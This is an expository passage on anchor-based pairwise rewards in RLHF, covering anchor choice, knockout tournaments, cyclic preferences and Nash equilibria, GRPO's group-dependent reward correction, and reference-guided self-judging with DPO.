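In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) compare each sampled answer with a fixed answer to the same prompt. To choose the fixed answer, they sample n answers from the starting model and keep the one a scalar reward model scores highest. They call it the "ground truth", but it is an anchor rather than a reference answer, since the model can produce a better one. The reward is the judge's probability that the new answer is better, averaged over both orders of presenting the two answers.

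Pairwise-RL uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO uses a second network, the value model, to predict the reward instead of sampling a group of answers. The advantage depends on how far the actual reward exceeds the prediction. An anchor makes the reward harder to predict, because the chance of winning depends on a text that the model in training is not given. Giving the value model the anchor worked better than withholding it on five of six skills. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, compared with 50.9 with ordinary PPO, and did better on six of eight public benchmarks.

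The researchers also varied the anchor's quality with a smaller model.

| Anchor | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 samples | 40.1 |
| One random sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

A stronger anchor gave a better model, up to a point. Xu, Zuo and colleagues attribute the decline after 30 to the scalar reward model, whose top choices become less reliable as the number of candidates grows. They attribute the single sample's poor result to its quality varying from prompt to prompt, whereas the worst of five is consistently poor. Differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to support such a detailed explanation, but a good, consistent anchor beat a random one by 2.5 points.

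A strong anchor can work in training, even though a middling one is advised for evaluation, because the model improves during training. It starts out losing to the best of 30 samples and later overtakes it, so the anchor is well matched for part of the run. The reward is also a probability, so an improvement from a 5% to a 10% chance of winning counts, whereas a judge that reported only wins and losses would usually report a loss both times. If the selection were perfect, a fresh sample would at first beat the best of 30 others only once in 31 attempts on average. With GRPO, groups of eight and win-or-lose rewards, about 79% of the groups would at first contain no winner, and the model would learn nothing from them. That is the chance, 30 in 38, that the best of all 38 samples is among the 30 from which the anchor came.

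A fixed anchor causes the opposite problem late in training, when nearly every answer beats it. If each answer independently has an 80% chance of beating the anchor, all eight win in 17% of groups. At 95%, all eight win in 66%. Jia and colleagues rejected fixed anchors because an answer from an earlier stage soon becomes too weak. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue for a fixed anchor because one drawn from the current model improves along with it, so the reward for the same answer keeps falling. Both drawbacks are real. A fixed anchor suits a short run in which the model doesn't improve much. In a long run, the developer can replace the anchors at intervals, as a benchmark's maintainers do. An anchor from the current group needs no replacement, but the average reward then stays near one half however much the model improves, so the developer needs a separate test to measure progress.

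When the reward is a win probability, the flattening near 100% can be useful. In the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate p changes with strength at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. A prompt the model wins 95% of the time therefore has only about a fifth as much influence as one it wins half the time, and the model gains little there from exaggerating whatever the judge liked. GRPO partly cancels this protection, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences within a group.

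### Knockout tournaments

A knockout tournament among eight sampled answers takes seven matches, as many as comparing seven of them with the eighth as an anchor. If an answer's reward is the number of matches it wins, one answer gets 3, one gets 2, two get 1 and four get 0, so the two answers get different rewards in 21 of the 28 possible pairs. With an anchor chosen at random from the eight, this is true of only 14 pairs on average, even if the anchor is included in the update with a reward of half a point.

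Some of the 21 pairs will be in the wrong order, though. In a random bracket, the second-best answer meets the best in the first round one time in seven and then receives the same reward as the worst. Seeding reduces this risk by keeping answers that seem strong apart in the early rounds. *ArenaRL* used a seeded bracket and came within half a point of the result from comparing every pair. The rounds of a knockout must also run one after another, whereas the judge can compare all the answers with an anchor at the same time.

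### The objective behind a fixed opponent

Training against a fixed anchor maximises the chance of beating that anchor. If the judge's preferences fit a single scale of strength, it also maximises the chance of beating any other opponent, because the strongest answer has the best chance against all of them. If the preferences run in a cycle, what the model learns depends on which anchor is used.

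Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with 80% probability. The table gives the win rate of each answer against five opponents.

| Opponent | A | B | C | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 20% | 80% | C |
| Always B | 80% | 50% | 20% | A |
| Always C | 20% | 80% | 50% | B |
| A half the time, B 30%, C 20% | 53% | 41% | 56% | C |
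| Each a third of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% | none |

A model trained against A learns to answer C and wins 80% of the time, but it would lose 80% of the time to a model that always answers B. Training against a mixture of answers does not solve the problem. In the fourth row, the best response is still to answer C every time, although its lead over A is small.

The last row suggests a different goal, a policy that no other policy beats. (A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each answer.) A model that gives A, B and C equally often wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, since neither side can gain by changing its play alone. Munos and colleagues made it the goal of a training method, Nash learning from human feedback. In the version that Vojnovic and Yun describe, two copies of the model play against each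 other and each pays a penalty for drifting from a starting policy π_ref. The solution satisfies

π(o) = π_ref(o) × exp(P(o beats π) / β) / Z

Here P(o beats π) is the chance that answer o beats an answer drawn from π itself, β sets the weight of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training against a fixed opponent gives the same formula with that opponent in place of π inside the exponential. In the example, if the starting policy gives the three answers equally often, so does the solution.

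A random anchor from the current group brings training closer to this goal, because the opponent is then the model itself. Vojnovic and Yun show that with groups of two and complementary preferences, GRPO's reward term matches the one in the Nash method, apart from constants. But the right equilibrium doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. A model that mostly answers C is rewarded for trying B. Once it mostly answers B, it is rewarded for trying A, and then C again. The penalty for drifting dampens this cycling, and Munos and colleagues' algorithm provably converges when the penalty is included.

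How much this matters depends on the judge. Strict cycles are uncommon among ordinary answers, so for most prompts a fixed anchor and the equilibrium should favour similar answers. Cycles are a greater concern in training than in evaluation, because training keeps pushing the model towards answers that win and may lead it to the few cases where the judge's preferences are inconsistent. Varying the opponents is an easy precaution. None of the anchor experiments described here measured whether the trained models had moved into such a cycle.

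### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Subtracting the group's mean reward is supposed to reduce noise without changing what the model learns on average. That is true if no answer affects the rewards of the others, as when the anchor comes from outside the group, such as the greedy answer or an older model's answer. If the anchor comes from inside the group, an answer can raise or lower the rewards of the rest, so subtracting the mean may change what the model learns.

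Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what the subtraction then does. Let own(y) be the reward that answer y can expect, and ext(y) the total reward that the other K − 1 answers can expect when y is among them. If GRPO only subtracts the mean and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, its average update favours answers with a high value of

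own(y) + α × ext(y), with α = −1/(K − 1)

To maximise the group's total reward, α would have to be +1. BRPO omits the subtraction, so its α is 0. In GRPO, α is negative, so an answer gains when the others' rewards fall. The "tournament" in the title refers to this competition.

For win rates within a group, the tournament does no harm. Every win is another answer's loss, so ext(y) is a constant minus own(y), and the expression becomes own(y) × K/(K − 1) plus a constant. With eight answers, GRPO multiplies the win-rate signal by 8/7 and leaves its direction unchanged. Maximising the group's total would be useless here, because the total number of wins is always the same. Gao, Shi and colleagues also show a counterpart to the cyclic example, in which rewards that only move points between answers can make the update rotate instead of climbing towards the maximum of any single quantity.

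The harm comes when a developer adds a bonus for variety, for instance to stop a story-writing model from producing the same plot every time. Two different answers raise each other's bonus, and GRPO counts that mutual benefit against them. A bonus based on pairs keeps only a fraction of its proper weight:

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

This is zero for groups of two, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight, and it never reaches one half. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human opinion on survey questions, with two samples per question. Training with GRPO made the model give the majority answer every time and raised its squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

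If a developer adds a variety bonus to a win rate measured against an anchor from the group, applying Team-GRPO to the sum would cancel the win rate. Applying it only to the bonus avoids this. If the anchor comes from outside the group, the win rate remains an ordinary reward, but the bonus still needs its own correction.

### Training with a reference answer in view

A reference answer can also guide the judge during training. Shi and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, each serving as its own judge. They first trained each model to imitate DeepSeek-V3's answers to a large set of instructions. Each model then judged pairs of answers using DeepSeek-V3's answer as the reference, and the researchers trained it on those verdicts with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without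 needing a numerical reward.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.1% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 74.1% |

On average, these win rates are 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than those of models that judged themselves without a reference. The results were comparable to training with ArmoRM, a specialised reward model of similar size that needed outside preference data. The gains over plain imitation were several times larger, so most of that improvement came from having the models judge themselves at all. The exact size of those gains is uncertain because the paper's abstract reports average gains of 20.2 and 17.1 points, which are higher than the maximum gains of 19.2 and 16.5 given in its introduction.

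The benefit fits the earlier finding that weak judges gain most from a stronger model's references. The improvement depends partly on DeepSeek-V3, which supplied the examples for the first stage and the references for the second. A developer without access to a better model could not expect the same result.

Both benchmarks measure success against an anchor, an older version of GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, the average win rate for the two models was 66.3% when trained without references and 71.6% when trained with them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this predicts that the version trained with references would win about 56% of direct comparisons with the other version. For Arena-Hard, the predicted figure is about 54%. These predictions depend on the assumptions behind any comparison through an anchor. A judge that favors the style of DeepSeek-V3's answers would also reward models for imitating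 it, whether or not the content had improved. The simplest check would be to have people directly compare the two trained versions' answers to prompts from neither benchmark.
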